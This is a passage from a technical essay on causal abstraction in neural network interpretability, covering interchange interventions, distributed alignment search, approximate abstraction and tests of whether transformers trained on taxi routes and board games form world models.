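| (0, 0) | (0, 0) |
| (1, 0) | (0.94, −0.34) |
| (0, 1) | (0.34, 0.94) |
| (1, 1) | (1.28, 0.60) |

Suppose we want the neurons to represent 1 for the second input and leave the first as it is. The neurons must then become (0.34, 0.94) if the first input is 0 and (1.28, 0.60) if it is 1. An ordinary intervention can't do both, because it writes the same values whatever the network would have computed, so setting the second quantity also overwrites the first.

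Geiger and colleagues solve this with what they call interventionals. An interventional takes the functions that compute one or more variables and returns new functions, so the result can depend on the values the neurons would have had without the intervention. In the example, it takes those values, rotates them back by 20 degrees, replaces the second coordinate with 1 and rotates the result forward again. Starting from (0.94, −0.34), the steps give (1, 0), then (1, 1), then (1.28, 0.60).

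Interventionals include every way of rewriting a model while keeping its variables, and most of them don't single out any part of it. Geiger and colleagues restrict them using two properties of ordinary interventions. The order of two interventions doesn't matter if they set different variables, and the later one overrides the earlier one if they set the same variable. An intervention algebra is a collection of interventionals that behaves exactly like the ordinary interventions on some set of variables.

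For example, setting the tens digit of a number to 4 and the units digit to 7 gives the same result in either order, and setting the tens digit again replaces the first choice. The digits therefore behave as separate variables, even if the model stores the whole number in one variable. Flipping a bit does not behave like setting a variable, because a second flip restores the original value, whereas setting a variable to the same value again changes nothing.

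The rotation passes the test, since setting one rotated coordinate leaves the other alone. We can also rewrite the whole model in those coordinates. This is a bijective translation, meaning one by an invertible map, so that nothing gets lost. If F computes all the variables from one another and φ is the change of coordinates, the translated model uses

F′ = φ ∘ F ∘ φ⁻¹,

which goes back to the old coordinates, computes there, and returns to the new ones. In the example, the translated neurons are simply copies of X1 and X2, and the output checks whether they add up to 2. Geiger and colleagues prove that a bijective translation is always an exact transformation, in which ordinary interventions on the new coordinates correspond to interventionals on the old ones. The proof works for any invertible φ, however complicated.

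An alignment map is a change of coordinates φ that prepares a network's activations for comparison with a high-level model. We can then look for a constructive abstraction among the new coordinates instead of among the neurons. Changing coordinates again within one group preserves such an abstraction, but mixing coordinates from different groups generally does not.

### Dropping variables, merging variables and merging values

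Geiger and colleagues define an alignment as the division into groups together with a function for each group that gives the value of its high-level variable. They count an intervention as translatable only if it sets whole groups, which excludes setting x0 alone. They also prove that three operations are enough to build any alignment: dropping the variables that belong to no group, merging each group into a single variable, and then merging values of that variable that the high-level model doesn't distinguish.

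In the five-unit network, we drop c and merge the three position units into one variable with the values (1, 0, 0), (0, 1, 0) and (0, 0, 1). The last operation only renames these values 0, 1 and 2, but in other cases it discards information. Geiger and colleagues borrow an example from the philosopher Stephen Yablo, in which a trained bird pecks at anything red. Crimson and scarlet have the same effect on this bird, so a good causal model merges them.

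Merging values is safe only if they have the same effects. Geiger and colleagues' own worked example shows how easily this goes wrong. A small network finds the larger of two positive numbers, x1 and x2:

- Y1 is x1 − x2 if that is positive, and 0 otherwise.
- Y2 is x2 − x1 if that is positive, and 0 otherwise.
- Y3 is x1 + x2.
- The output is half of Y1 + Y2 + Y3.

They drop Y3, so the output now takes x1 + x2 directly from the inputs. They merge Y1 and Y2 into one variable, then reduce its values to 1 if x1 ≥ x2 and 0 otherwise. The resulting model outputs x1 if the variable is 1 and x2 if it is 0, which is correct for every pair of inputs.

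They call the result a constructive abstraction, but it fails when we intervene on the merged variable. Although the simplified model gives the same output as the network on every input, it doesn't match how the network works inside. When the network runs on 3 and 1, (Y1, Y2) is (2, 0) and the output is 3. If we replace (2, 0) with (5, 0), the values for 6 and 1, the output changes to 4.5. The merged variable equals 1 for both pairs, so the simplified model's output stays at 3.

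### Measuring how far two models disagree

A single bad intervention is enough to break an exact transformation, and trained networks are rarely perfect. Geiger and colleagues therefore define a graded version, approximate abstraction, from three ingredients:

- a similarity measure, Sim, which compares two high-level states and returns a number
- a probability distribution P over the interventions that ω can translate
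- a statistic S, such as the average, which reduces the resulting numbers to one

We compute the score by drawing interventions I from P, calculating Sim(τ(Solve(L_I)), Solve(H_ω(I))) for each, and applying S to the results. Sim may measure either closeness or distance, so interpreting a score requires knowing which. Interchange-intervention accuracy is the special case in which Sim is 1 if the outputs match and 0 otherwise, and S is the average.

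For example, they compare ordinary addition with a model that handles only multiples of 10, so τ rounds every number down to a multiple of 10. For 14 + 13, the rounded sum is 20, and so is the sum of the rounded numbers. For 17 + 15, the rounded sum is 30, but 10 + 10 is 20. The error is 10 when the last digits add up to 10 or more, which happens for 45 of the 100 possible pairs of last digits, and zero otherwise. The average error is 4.5, and the largest is 10.

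*Approximate Causal Abstraction* (Beckers, Eberhardt and Halpern, 2019) starts by defining the error as the largest distance between the results of the two routes through the diagram, across all permitted interventions and all sets of background conditions. This maximum is zero exactly when H is a τ-abstraction of L. An average error of zero guarantees less, because interventions with probability zero can have errors that don't change the average. *Multi-Level Causal Embeddings* (2026) also defines its abstraction error as a maximum over diagrams.

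However, the worst case can be too rare to matter. A room can average 70°F because a heater warms it evenly, or because someone superheats one corner and freezes the rest. An abstraction that uses only the average temperature will fail badly in the second case, which hardly ever occurs. Beckers and colleagues therefore propose averaging the abstraction's error over the low-level ways of carrying out each high-level intervention, weighted by likelihood, and then taking the largest of these averages.

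They also show that a small error in the low-level model can become a large one after translation. Suppose τ maps y to "lamp on" whenever y exceeds 0.5, and to "lamp off" otherwise. If a network holds y at 0.49 when it should be 0.51, the activation is off by only 0.02, but τ maps it to "lamp off" when the lamp should be on. Similar activations therefore don't guarantee a small high-level error unless we also know how much τ can magnify a difference.

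### A move that sticks

A damaged version of the five-unit network shows how the measures come apart. "Move" still passes the 1 from x0 to x1 and from x1 to x2, but once the 1 is in x2 it stays there. "Toggle" works as before. The table compares the cell that τ reads from the network with the robot's real cell:

| Starting cell | Network after 1, 2 and 3 moves | Environment after 1, 2 and 3 moves |
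|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1, 2, 2 | 1, 2, 0 |
| 1 | 2, 2, 2 | 2, 0, 1 |
| 2 | 2, 2, 2 | 0, 1, 2 |

The lamp may be on or off in each cell, so every row covers two of the six states. For one move, the square commutes from four of the six states. If we compare only the final states after three moves, the two routes agree from the two states in cell 2, even though they disagreed after the first move. The real robot has gone once around the ring and returned to cell 2, while the network's robot has stayed there throughout. From the second move on, the network's robot is always in cell 2, so the final states agree for two of the six starting states after any larger number of moves. If we require agreement after every move, no starting state meets the requirement for three moves.

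Let the distance between two high-level states be 0 if they are equal and 1 if they differ, and let the permitted interventions set the robot and the lamp to any of the six states before one action. If all states are equally likely, the average error of "move" is 1/3. If a coin toss chooses between "move" and "toggle", the average error falls to 1/6, because "toggle" always works. If the robot starts in cell 2 in only one test in a hundred, the average error of "move" is 0.01, and the damaged network looks almost perfect.

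The worst-case error is 1 in each of these cases, and a single move is enough to reveal it. But it would also be 1 for a network in which every move failed, so it doesn't measure how much of the ring the network gets right. It would be 0 if the permitted interventions never put the robot in cell 2 before a move, because the maximum is taken only over those interventions.

The choice of distance can also hide the fault. If we compare only the lamp, a single move produces no error from any state, because moving never changes the lamp. The fault appears after "move, toggle" from cell 2, because the real robot reaches cell 0 and flips the lamp, while the network leaves it unchanged. A test based only on a network's output must therefore run long enough for an error in the hidden state to affect that output.

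### Abstraction as a translation of queries

The definitions in this literature differ in what they map and in which direction. Lorenz and Tull (2026), in *Causal and Compositional Abstraction*, bring most of them under one scheme with the help of category theory, the mathematics of processes and how they combine. They describe a model by the queries we can put to it. One query might ask for the outputs given the inputs, and another for the outputs given the inputs and a chosen value of some variable. An abstraction pairs each high-level query Q_H with one or more low-level queries Q_L, such that

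τ ∘ Q_L = Q_H ∘ τ.

This is the commuting square again, with queries in place of time steps. In category theory, a natural transformation is a family of translations that makes all such squares commute.

Lorenz and Tull distinguish two directions of translation. A downward abstraction maps each high-level query to a low-level one. For the five-unit network, it maps "what happens if we set p?" to "what happens if we set the three position units?", without specifying the values. An upward abstraction maps concrete low-level interventions to high-level ones. For example, it translates setting the position units to (1, 0, 0) as "set p to 0". Several low-level interventions may have the same translation. Exact transformations are upward abstractions. Constructive abstractions are usually presented as upward too, but Lorenz and Tull consider the downward form more fundamental because it follows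 from the structure of the two models rather than from a list of individual interventions.

Their scheme also leads to a stricter notion, mechanism-level abstraction. Like an ordinary constructive abstraction, it requires the two models to give matching answers to queries, but it also requires each function in the high-level model to match some arrangement of functions in the low-level model. The five-unit network satisfies this because its rules for the position units and for y match the environment's rules for p and l one by one.

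This stricter notion is closer than matching answers alone to what "implements" suggests when the claim is about how a network computes the next state. Lorenz and Tull find that the definition in *Causal Abstractions, Categorically Unified*, once corrected, amounts to this notion. They characterise mathematically which constructive abstractions meet it, but leave open how often typical examples do.

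## When the control-theory diagram and the causal diagram agree

For a network that runs through time, the commuting squares of control theory and causal abstraction are the same condition, provided that every intervention replaces the network's whole state and τ is the same function at every step.

### Unrolling both systems

To treat a recurrent network as a causal model, we unroll it by giving its state a separate variable at each time step (h₀, h₁, h₂ and so on). The actions a₀, a₁, a₂ are external inputs, and each later state is given by h_{t+1} = g(h_t, a_t). The environment receives the same actions, and its states s₀, s₁, s₂ follow s_{t+1} = f(s_t, a_t).

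The permitted interventions set the actions and replace the network's whole state at one or more time steps. The map ω translates "set h_t to h" as "set s_t to τ(h)" and leaves the actions unchanged. We assume that τ maps the network's usual starting state to the environment's, and that for every environment state there is some network state that τ maps to it.

Suppose first that the environment is an exact transformation of the network. Choose any permitted state h and any action a, set h_t to h and a_t to a, and compare the models one step later. The network is in g(h, a), which τ translates as τ(g(h, a)). The environment started from τ(h) and is now in f(τ(h), a). Exactness requires these to be equal, so

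τ(g(h, a)) = f(τ(h), a).

For the converse, suppose that this equation holds for every permitted state and every action. We need to show that τ(h_t) = s_t at every step, whatever the intervention. The proof is by induction:

- At the start, either the intervention sets h₀, in which case ω sets s₀ to τ(h₀), or both models begin in their usual starting states, which τ matches.
- Now assume that τ(h_t) = s_t. If the intervention sets h_{t+1}, then ω sets s_{t+1} to match. If it does not, then τ(h_{t+1}) = τ(g(h_t, a_t)) = f(τ(h_t), a_t) = f(s_t, a_t) = s_{t+1}.

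*Unsupervised Causal Abstractions Discovery* (2026) uses the same kind of induction to prove that its abstraction diagram commutes, but the induction runs over a causal graph instead of over time, starting with the variables that have no causes.

The second step of the proof applies the equation to whatever state the network has reached, so the network must never leave the set of permitted states. The states it reaches without intervention always form such a set. If we permit only those, a whole-state intervention copies the state from another run. The network then continues exactly as that other run would have with the same actions, because its next state depends only on its current state and the action. Whole-state swaps therefore produce nothing that ordinary runs don't, so the causal condition adds nothing to the control-theory square.

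### A map that changes from step to step

The proof uses the same τ throughout, but the definitions of causal abstraction don't require this. In a constructive abstraction, Geiger and colleagues give each high-level variable its own function, and s₃ and s₄ are different variables. With a separate map for each step, the square becomes

τ_{t+1}(g(h, a)) = f(τ_t(h), a),

and the maps can do work that the network does not do.

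Put the robot on a ring of three cells with a moving belt that carries it one cell forward at every step. If it waits, it moves only with the belt. If it steps, it gains one more cell. So f(p, wait) = p+1 and f(p, step) = p+2, both mod 3. Now take a network that counts only the robot's own steps: g(x, wait) = x and g(x, step) = x+1 mod 3. With τ_t(x) = x+t mod 3, the square commutes for both actions:

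- Wait: τ_{t+1}(x) = x+t+1 = f(x+t, wait)
- Step: τ_{t+1}(x+1) = x+t+2 = f(x+t, step)

Nothing in this network corresponds to the belt; the maps supply its motion by adding t. No single τ could do this, because "wait" leaves x unchanged but always changes the robot's cell.

If the environment receives no actions as input, the maps can supply all the dynamics. Let the network stay in one state h forever, and let τ_t(h) be the state that the environment reaches from τ₀(h) after t steps. The square then commutes for every such environment. The philosopher Hilary Putnam used a similar construction in 1988 to argue that every ordinary open physical system, even a rock, implements every finite automaton without inputs. A rock is never in exactly the same physical state twice, so we can label its successive states A, B, A, B, and it appears to implement an automaton that alternates between A and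 B.

Chalmers (1996), in *Does a Rock Implement Every Finite-State Automaton?*, objects that an implementation must also make the right transitions under conditions that did not occur on that run, and from states that the run never visited. This stricter standard is still easy to meet. Chalmers proves that a system implements every automaton without inputs if it has a clock, which passes reliably through a series of different states, and a "dial", which stays wherever someone sets it. The map from the system's states to the automaton's states is now fixed, but it can depend on the state of the clock.

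Requiring a fixed τ is therefore a weaker safeguard than it seems, and many transformers have a clock because they receive each input's position in the sequence. Inputs are a stronger safeguard, because a clock runs the same way whatever the input and so can't reproduce an environment in which different actions lead to different states. In the belt example, the changing maps could supply the belt's motion because it is the same for both actions, but the network itself had to count the steps.

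### Where the two conditions differ

The two squares are equivalent in form, but the theorems and definitions around them differ in the direction of the map, the states they cover and the inputs they allow.

Causal abstraction maps the network onto the model of the environment, so the network may contain details that the environment lacks. The internal model principle maps in the other direction, from the environment onto the controller, so the environment may contain details that the controller lacks. An idle unit in the network can prevent this second map from existing, but it doesn't affect the first map, τ, which does not depend on that unit.

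Sometimes neither map exists. Take the ring of six cells on which the robot disturbs the plant in cells 0 and 3. Its controller counts x = 0, 1, 2 and also stores a bit d that never changes. Both systems have six states. The controller returns to the same state after three steps, but by then the robot is on the opposite side of the ring, so no τ can translate controller states into cells. A map from cells to controller states can't reach all six of them either, because the robot visits every cell in one circuit while d keeps its value. What the two systems share is a ring of three cells:

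```
     controller (x, d)  ────►  x  ◄────  robot's cell w
                 ignore d         w mod 3
```

Both arrows commute with time evolution. A network and an environment can each contain something the other lacks and still match in a shared simplification. If each system maps onto the other and both are finite, then each has at least as many states as the other, so both maps are one-to-one. Baltieri and colleagues point out that such a map is part of an outside observer's description of the two systems, not a mechanism in the controller, and this is also true of τ.

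The control theorem also covers only the states that occur during successful regulation. To see what an intervention adds, suppose the three-cell ring and its controller are on target, with the robot in cell 1. We change the controller's state from 1 to 0 and leave everything else alone. If the controller implements the ring, this change should have the same effect on the controller as moving the robot back to cell 0.

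| Steps after the intervention | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Controller's state | 0 | 1 | 2 | 0 | 2 |
| Cell predicted by the intervention | 0 | 1 | 2 | 0 | 1 |
| Robot's real cell | 1 | 2 | 0 | 1 | 2 |

For three steps, the controller updates the false position just as the environment would. Then the robot's uncancelled disturbance reaches the controller as an error signal, and the controller resets itself to match the real robot. If we also hold the error signal at zero, the controller keeps matching the prediction. An intervention on a working regulator therefore tests its internal model only while its feedback is cut. Cutting the feedback enforces the theorem's autonomy assumption in the experiment.

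Finally, the square for networks allows a new action at every step, while the controller in Hepburn and Wonham's theorem runs on its own once it is on target. Baltieri and colleagues explain why the theorem needs the controller to run on its own. Their definition of a model requires the inputs of the modelled system to cover all the inputs of the model. An environment without inputs effectively has one constant input, so its model can't have more than one.

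### What behaviour already settles

So far, we have taken τ as given. Whether a suitable τ exists depends on what else we require of it. Suppose the square commutes and the network's output must equal the lamp reading in τ(h). Then h and τ(h) give the same future readings, which on the ring with the lamp leaves only one possible τ(h).

The reverse also holds. Suppose that each network state gives the same readings as some environment state, whatever actions follow. Call that environment state τ(h). To check the square, take any action a and any later series of actions u:

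- The readings from g(h, a) during u are those that h gives during u if a comes first.
- Since h and τ(h) give the same readings, these are also the readings that τ(h) gives during u if a comes first.
- Those are the readings that f(τ(h), a) gives during u.

Therefore g(h, a) and f(τ(h), a) give the same readings for every u. Only one environment state gives those readings, so τ(g(h, a)) = f(τ(h), a).

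If an environment has no redundant states, meaning that no two states share all their future readings, τ exists exactly when the network's outputs are always right, and it is unique. The whole-state square then gives no information about the inside of the network beyond what perfect behaviour already implies.

The result fails when the environment has redundant states. Suppose we observe only whether the robot on the six-cell ring is causing a disturbance. A network that counts 0, 1, 2 can reproduce these observations perfectly, but as we saw, no τ can map its three states to the six cells in a way that commutes. The network does map onto the three-cell ring we get by merging opposite cells.

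This argument is a version of the Myhill–Nerode theorem, which shows that each state of the smallest automaton for a task corresponds to a class of histories that allow the same continuations. As Chalmers notes, it follows that two automata whose outputs depend on their inputs in the same way both implement a common, simpler automaton. A network with perfect outputs therefore shares such a simplification with its environment, even if neither maps onto the other.

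The output requirement also sets a minimum for what a model must track. Without it, a model that tracks nothing would be perfect, because it is always in the same state and so predicts its own next state without error. Once a model of the ring has to give the lamp reading, it must track all six states to satisfy the square, but nothing limits how much more a network can store.

### A network that stores its whole history

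A network that stores only the list of its past actions is at the opposite extreme from the empty model. Its square commutes if τ replays the list through f. This works for any deterministic environment driven by the same actions, including the ring with the lamp, a ring of a thousand cells, or a maze in which "move" and "toggle" mean something else. For each environment, τ is a single fixed function that covers every state the actions can reach. The same network therefore maps homomorphically onto all these environments, though it was built without information about any of them.

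If the outputs must match too, the network needs a correct readout, but this requirement excludes fewer systems than one might hope. Chalmers considers a system that has a dial and keeps a record of its inputs, and shows that it implements every automaton whose outputs depend on inputs in the same way as its own. For example, one automaton always outputs zero. Another receives a number, does a long calculation to determine whether it is prime, and outputs zero either way. If the first is given a dial and a record of its inputs, it implements the second. Chalmers finds this result quite counterintuitive but accepts that it follows from the definition.

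The usual way of fitting a map for an interchange intervention can't expose such a network either. Geiger and colleagues run both models on the same input and map the network's activations to the value the high-level variable takes. They point out that this fails if two inputs produce the same activations but require different high-level values, in which case the claimed abstraction is false. A network that stores its whole history never produces the same activations for two different inputs, so no pair of inputs can refute the claim this way.

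A transformer comes close to this case because it keeps its earlier inputs, or activations computed from them, available at every later step. If we count all of that as its state, the square alone barely constrains the network. A stronger claim needs interventions on parts of the state, limits on τ, or evidence that the network merges histories that lead to the same place.

### Changing one part of the state

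Chalmers's own remedy is to describe the states of both systems as several components that can vary independently. The ring with the lamp shows how this detects a network that only stores its history. Suppose the network keeps two copies of its list of actions, and τ computes the robot's position from the first copy and the lamp's state from the second. τ then translates each whole state correctly.

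Suppose we run the network once on "toggle", which gives position 0 with the lamp on, and once on "move", which gives position 1 with the lamp off. We then copy the first list from the second run into the first run. The lists are now (move) and (toggle), which τ translates as cell 1 with the lamp on. If we toggle now, the lamp should stay on, because the robot isn't in cell 0. But the second list becomes (toggle, toggle), which τ translates as "lamp off". The network fails this test because its two lists never affect each other, whereas on the ring the position decides whether a toggle works. The five-unit network passes because y flips only if x0 = 1.

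A history-storing system can pass even this test if every component records the previous contents of all the components. Chalmers calculates that with three components, the records triple in length at every step. After 100 steps they are about 5 × 10⁴⁷ times as long, and the system would soon be larger than the known universe. Chalmers still regards such systems as false implementations that the definition ought to exclude. One suggestion is to require a uniform mechanism behind each transition, but Chalmers leaves open how to state this precisely.

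The test also depends on what counts as a part. Chalmers requires each component to occupy its own region of the system, because if any function of the whole state could serve as a component, any system that implemented the whole states would automatically implement the parts. He admits that separate regions may be too strict a requirement, since a computer with virtual memory can keep the same variable in different places at different times. In a trained network, the alignment map takes the place of the regions, so it matters how the map is restricted. *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma* (2025) shows that passing the test means little when the map is unrestricted.

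Restricting τ can exclude a network that stores its action history, even without interventions. To find the robot's cell from a list of actions, τ has to count the moves and take the remainder after division by 3. A linear function of the list can count the moves, but it can't take the remainder. If we require τ to be linear, the network itself must wrap the robot's position around the ring.

### Do trained networks merge histories?

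A network that models the ring should treat a history of three moves like an empty history. Vafa and colleagues turned this idea into two tests for models that generate sequences. Both tests compare the continuations a model accepts, meaning those in which it gives every step a probability above a threshold (0.01 in the taxi experiments).

The sequence-compression test checks whether the model accepts the same continuations after two different histories that lead to the same state. The sequence-distinction test uses two histories that lead to different states and looks at the shortest continuations that are valid from the first state but not the second. Recall is the share of these continuations that the model accepts after the first history and rejects after the second. Precision is the share of the model's distinctions that are real.

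It is important to test the shortest continuations that distinguish two states, because the states can agree on a vast number of others. For one pair of positions in the column-filling game, about 8.8 × 10²⁷ continuations of 29 moves are valid from both. The model that picks columns at random therefore does well on next moves but has zero recall on the distinction test. Vafa and colleagues prove that a model recovers the whole automaton if it accepts exactly the valid next steps after every valid history, but a model that is almost always right about the next step may still be far from recovering it.

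The three transformers trained on Manhattan taxi routes differed sharply:

| Training routes | Compression precision | Distinction precision | Distinction recall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shortest paths | 0.10 | 0.35 | 0.20 |
| Noisy shortest paths | 0.05 | 0.37 | 0.24 |
| Random walks | 0.50 | 0.99 | 1.00 |

The network trained on random walks almost always told different states apart but often failed to treat two routes to the same state alike. It also coped much better with detours. When its lowest-ranked legal turn replaced its choice at 10% of steps, its routes remained valid, and at 75% about half did. In the board game Othello, a network trained on synthetic games did well on both tests, while one trained on championship games failed to group most pairs of openings that led to the same board. Vafa and colleagues also gave seating puzzles to language models. GPT-4, an OpenAI model from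 2023, solved every fully specified puzzle but scored 0.21 for compression and 0.56 for distinction recall.

These tests use only a model's outputs. By the argument from behaviour, perfect scores on all histories would show that a suitable τ exists. They wouldn't show that the network's internal states merge, since a network that stored its whole history and had a perfect readout would also pass both tests. A low score is more informative because it shows that no exact τ exists for that network.

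Later work looks for merging inside the network. *Finite State Automata Inside Transformers with Chain-of-Thought* (2025) studies transformers that write out intermediate steps while they track a state. For two prompts that lead to the same state, it divides the number of neurons active on both by the number active on either. The average ratio was close to 1 at every intermediate step, which would be unlikely if the neurons simply recorded the different histories.

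Training can also encourage merging. *Toward Consistent World Models with Multi-Token Prediction and Latent Semantic Enhancement* (2026) trained networks on the shortest taxi routes to predict several turns ahead instead of one. Different routes to the same place then produced more similar activations, and compression precision rose, but distinction precision fell slightly. Networks that merge more histories also risk merging some that should stay separate. *Next-Latent Prediction Transformers Learn Compact World Models* (2025) trained a transformer on the random walks to predict its own next internal state as well as the next turn. Its representation became more compact, and a map reconstructed from its routes looked more like Manhattan.

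### A faithful map with a low compression score

The random-walk network may have a good map despite its score of 0.50. In *World Modeling in Transformers*, Beckmann, Queloz and Freitas (2026) examined the same network's activations. For each intersection, they averaged the activations from rides passing through it and subtracted the overall average, which gave a direction in activation space for that intersection. At the best layer, the average nearest to the current activation identified the current intersection in 99.7% of cases.

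They then inspected 146 pairs of routes from the compression test, 94 of which had failed it. In every pair, both routes decoded to the correct shared intersection. When they kept the routes fixed but moved the destination farther away, which lengthened the continuations, the compression score fell from 0.983 to 0.167. Both routes still decoded to the correct intersection in 99.8% of conditions. Across seven ranges of distance, the score fell as illegal moves rose (correlation −0.957).

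Beckmann and colleagues conclude that the test measures how hard the whole ride is rather than a disagreement about where the two routes end. The directions for the 4,516 intersections overlap, since 90% of their variance lies in 244 of the network's 1,600 dimensions. Late in a long ride with the destination still far away, which is rare in training, the signal for the true intersection weakens and another intersection's signal can replace it. Adding the correct intersection's direction after every move raised the compression score from 0.524 to 0.691, so these errors explain part of the shortfall.

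However, if two routes left the network in exactly the same state, every continuation would have the same probability after both, no matter how hard it was to predict. The failures therefore show that the network's state retains some information about the route, which affects later predictions even when the decoded intersection is the same. Vafa and colleagues are right that the network doesn't fully merge the two histories, but this doesn't make its map of the streets wrong. Their verdict is better supported for the other two networks. By Beckmann and colleagues' measure, only 13% of intersections decoded correctly at least nine times in ten in the network trained on shortest paths, and 17% in the one trained on noisy shortest paths.

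A transformer could in principle find its position by replaying the list of turns, as the history-storing network's τ does. Beckmann and colleagues tested this on rides of 27 to 34 moves. When they removed the position information from the activations at all earlier steps, the share of correctly decoded positions fell from 99.8% to 14.8%. When they kept it at only the last six steps, the share was 91.7%. Removing the activation directions that encode the earlier turns had almost no effect. The network therefore updates a running estimate of its position, much as a transition map would.

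In their most direct test of the square, they add one intersection's direction to the activations, give the network a move, and check which intersection's direction grows most. The starting intersection serves as τ(h), and the street map determines f(τ(h), a). Across 8,934 streets, the correct next intersection ranked first among all 4,516 in 76.6% of cases and in the top five in 93.3%.

If a network made independent errors at that rate, it would get ten moves in a row right only about 7% of the time, far below its accuracy on real rides. One likely reason for the gap is that the test replaces the other activations in a four-token prompt with averages, so the network can't use its record of earlier positions to correct itself. The injected activations may also differ from any in an ordinary ride. The test measures how well the square commutes for these artificial states, which may differ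 from how well it commutes for the states the network normally visits.

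## How interchange interventions are run and scored

An interchange intervention inserts activations from another run of the same network, so every inserted value is one the network has produced itself. Geiger, Lu and colleagues (2021) developed such interventions into a test of causal abstraction in *Causal Abstractions of Neural Networks*.

### One swap, step by step

Their introductory example is a network that adds three numbers, x, y and z. The hypothesis is that it adds x and y first and then adds z, so the high-level model has a variable S = x + y and outputs S + z. One test of the hypothesis has five steps:

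1. Choose the high-level variable, here S, and a site in the network that might hold it. A site is a set of activations, such as some of the units in one layer.
2. Run the network on a source input, say (4, 5, 6), and record the activations at the site.
3. Run the network on a base input, say (1, 2, 3), and overwrite the site with the recorded activations.
4. Let the network finish the run from there and read its output.
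5. Make the matching swap in the high-level model. S takes the value 9 from the source, z is still 3, and the output is 12.

The swap succeeds if the network also outputs 12. If it still outputs 6, the site had no effect on the answer. If it outputs 15, the site passed on the source's z along with the sum.

One success may be a coincidence, so *Inducing Causal Structure for Interpretable Neural Networks* (2021) defines abstraction as agreement for every base and every source. This can require many tests. Suppose the input is two pairs of objects, each object is one of three kinds, and the network has to say whether the objects are equal in both pairs or in neither. This task has 81 inputs and 6,561 ordered pairs of base and source. Swapping two variables at once, each from its own source, gives 531,441 combinations.

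### Interchange-intervention accuracy

Interchange-intervention accuracy (IIA) is the share of swaps that succeed. In the notation for approximate abstraction, Geiger and colleagues define it as

IIA = E[ 1( out τ(Solve(L_I)) = out Solve(H_ω(I)) ) ].

The swap I comes from a chosen probability distribution P, and ω(I) is the matching swap in the high-level model. "Out" keeps only the output variables. 1(…) equals 1 if the equation inside holds and 0 if it doesn't, and E is the average over P. If base and source are always the same input, a swap changes nothing and IIA is the network's ordinary accuracy.

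The 2021 experiments used a stricter summary than an average. The researchers trained BERT, an early language model, to judge whether one sentence follows from another. They drew 1,000 examples that it judged correctly and tried swaps for all one million ordered pairs at each candidate site. They then looked for the largest set of examples in which every swap succeeded in both directions. Probes could decode the relation between the sentences' object phrases at nearly every site, but swaps singled out only a few.

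An average interchange intervention accuracy (IIA) can hide the fact that a hypothesis holds for some inputs and fails for others. In *Bucketing the Good Apples*, Li, Tan and colleagues (2026) trained a small language model to compute "(A and B) or C" and found a site that seemed to hold the final answer, with an IIA of about 0.78. The successes were concentrated among inputs for which "A and B" is false. For those inputs the final answer is simply C, so a site that tracks only C appears to hold the whole answer. The hypothesis was nearly exact on one part of the inputs and wrong on the rest.

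### Swapping directions instead of units

Whole neurons are often the wrong thing to swap. In the earlier example, the network's two neurons hold its inputs rotated by 20 degrees, and it outputs 1 only if both inputs are 1. If the base is (1, 0) and the source is (0, 1), swapping the second input in the high-level model gives (1, 1), so the model outputs 1. Swapping the second neuron in the network gives neuron values of (0.94, 0.94), which rotate back to inputs of (0.56, 1.20). These add up to about 1.77 instead of 2, so the network outputs 0.

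A distributed interchange intervention rotates the activations of both runs, swaps some of the rotated coordinates and rotates the result back:

h_new = R⁻¹( (1 − D) R h_base + D R h_source ).

Here R is the rotation, and D is a diagonal matrix with a 1 for each coordinate that we swap and a 0 for each of the others. In the example, swapping the second rotated coordinate gives the neurons their values for (1, 1), so the network outputs 1, as predicted.

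In a trained network nobody knows the rotation beforehand. Geiger, Wu and colleagues (2023), in *Finding Alignments Between Interpretable Causal Variables and Distributed Neural Representations*, proposed distributed alignment search (DAS), which learns it by gradient descent. DAS looks for the R that minimises

Σ Loss( network's output after the swap with R, high-level model's output after the matching swap ),

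where the sum runs over the base and source inputs in a training set. The loss is usually cross-entropy, which is small when the network gives a high probability to the answer that the high-level model predicts.

Training changes only the rotation R. The researcher fixes the network's weights, the high-level model, the site and the number of coordinates for each variable. *Interpretability at Scale* (2023) introduces a variant called Boundless DAS, which learns how much of each coordinate to take from the source, so the researcher no longer has to choose the number of coordinates. The formula also works with any invertible map in place of the rotation, but a more flexible map makes the test easier to pass.

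On the task with two pairs of objects, DAS tested a high-level model with one variable per pair for whether the two objects are equal. It found a rotation with an IIA of 1.00 in the first layer of a 16-unit-wide network. A brute-force search over groups of neurons reached only 0.60, where guessing gives 0.50. A rival high-level model that stores the identity of the first object scored about 0.5 in every layer of that network. These figures are the best of three training runs and were measured on the training data, so they may be somewhat optimistic.

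The choice of loss also affects what DAS finds. Cross-entropy keeps falling as the output moves further towards the source's answer, even after the network has switched to it. *Whose Effect Is It?* (Tanyel and Ayvaz, 2026) compared swapping learned directions with swapping the whole state at the same site, which involves no learning. In six small language models tested on film reviews, swapping one learned direction just before the output shifted the log odds of the answer between 2.0 and 4.8 times as far as swapping the whole state.

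Swapping part of the state can have a larger effect than swapping all of it if the remaining coordinates have an opposing effect. When Tanyel and Ayvaz trained DAS to match the effect of the whole swap instead, most of the excess disappeared. The excess often doesn't show up in IIA, which counts only whether the answer switched. Researchers should therefore report the effect of a whole-state swap alongside a DAS result.

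### What the score leaves out

IIA compares outputs, so a site can score well even if it contains much more than the variable in the high-level model. In one DAS experiment, a language model judged pairs of sentences that differed in one word, such as "taxi" and "car". Swapping the variable that represents whether the first word implies the second gave an IIA of 1.00. But a second rotation, within the directions that DAS had found, isolated the identity of a word with an IIA of about 0.97. Geiger and colleagues conclude that these directions stored the two words rather than the relation between them. The network could compute the relation later and still produce the expected output after every swap.

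An interchange intervention sets a site only to values that some input produces, so it can't show what other values would do. But the swap joins part of one run to the rest of another, and the network may never reach that combination in an ordinary run. *Addressing divergent representations from causal interventions on neural networks* (2025) examines how such swaps push a network into states unlike its natural ones. A swap may therefore fail because the network can't handle the combination, even if the site holds the right variable in ordinary runs.

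The score also depends on which pairs of runs are chosen. Grant, Goodman and McClelland (2025), in *Emergent Symbol-like Number Variables in Artificial Neural Networks*, swapped a count between runs of recurrent networks. Interchange intervention accuracy (IIA) fell when the counts were large or far apart, so a sample dominated by small counts gives a better score for the same network.

The result can depend on which run is the base. *Programmable Semantic Interventions* (2026) reports swaps between multiple-choice questions with digits as answer labels and questions with the original labels. The answer moved to the source's position in 92% to 96% of pairs when the source had the digit labels, but in only 45% to 49% when the base had them, although the model answered 95% of the digit-labelled questions correctly.

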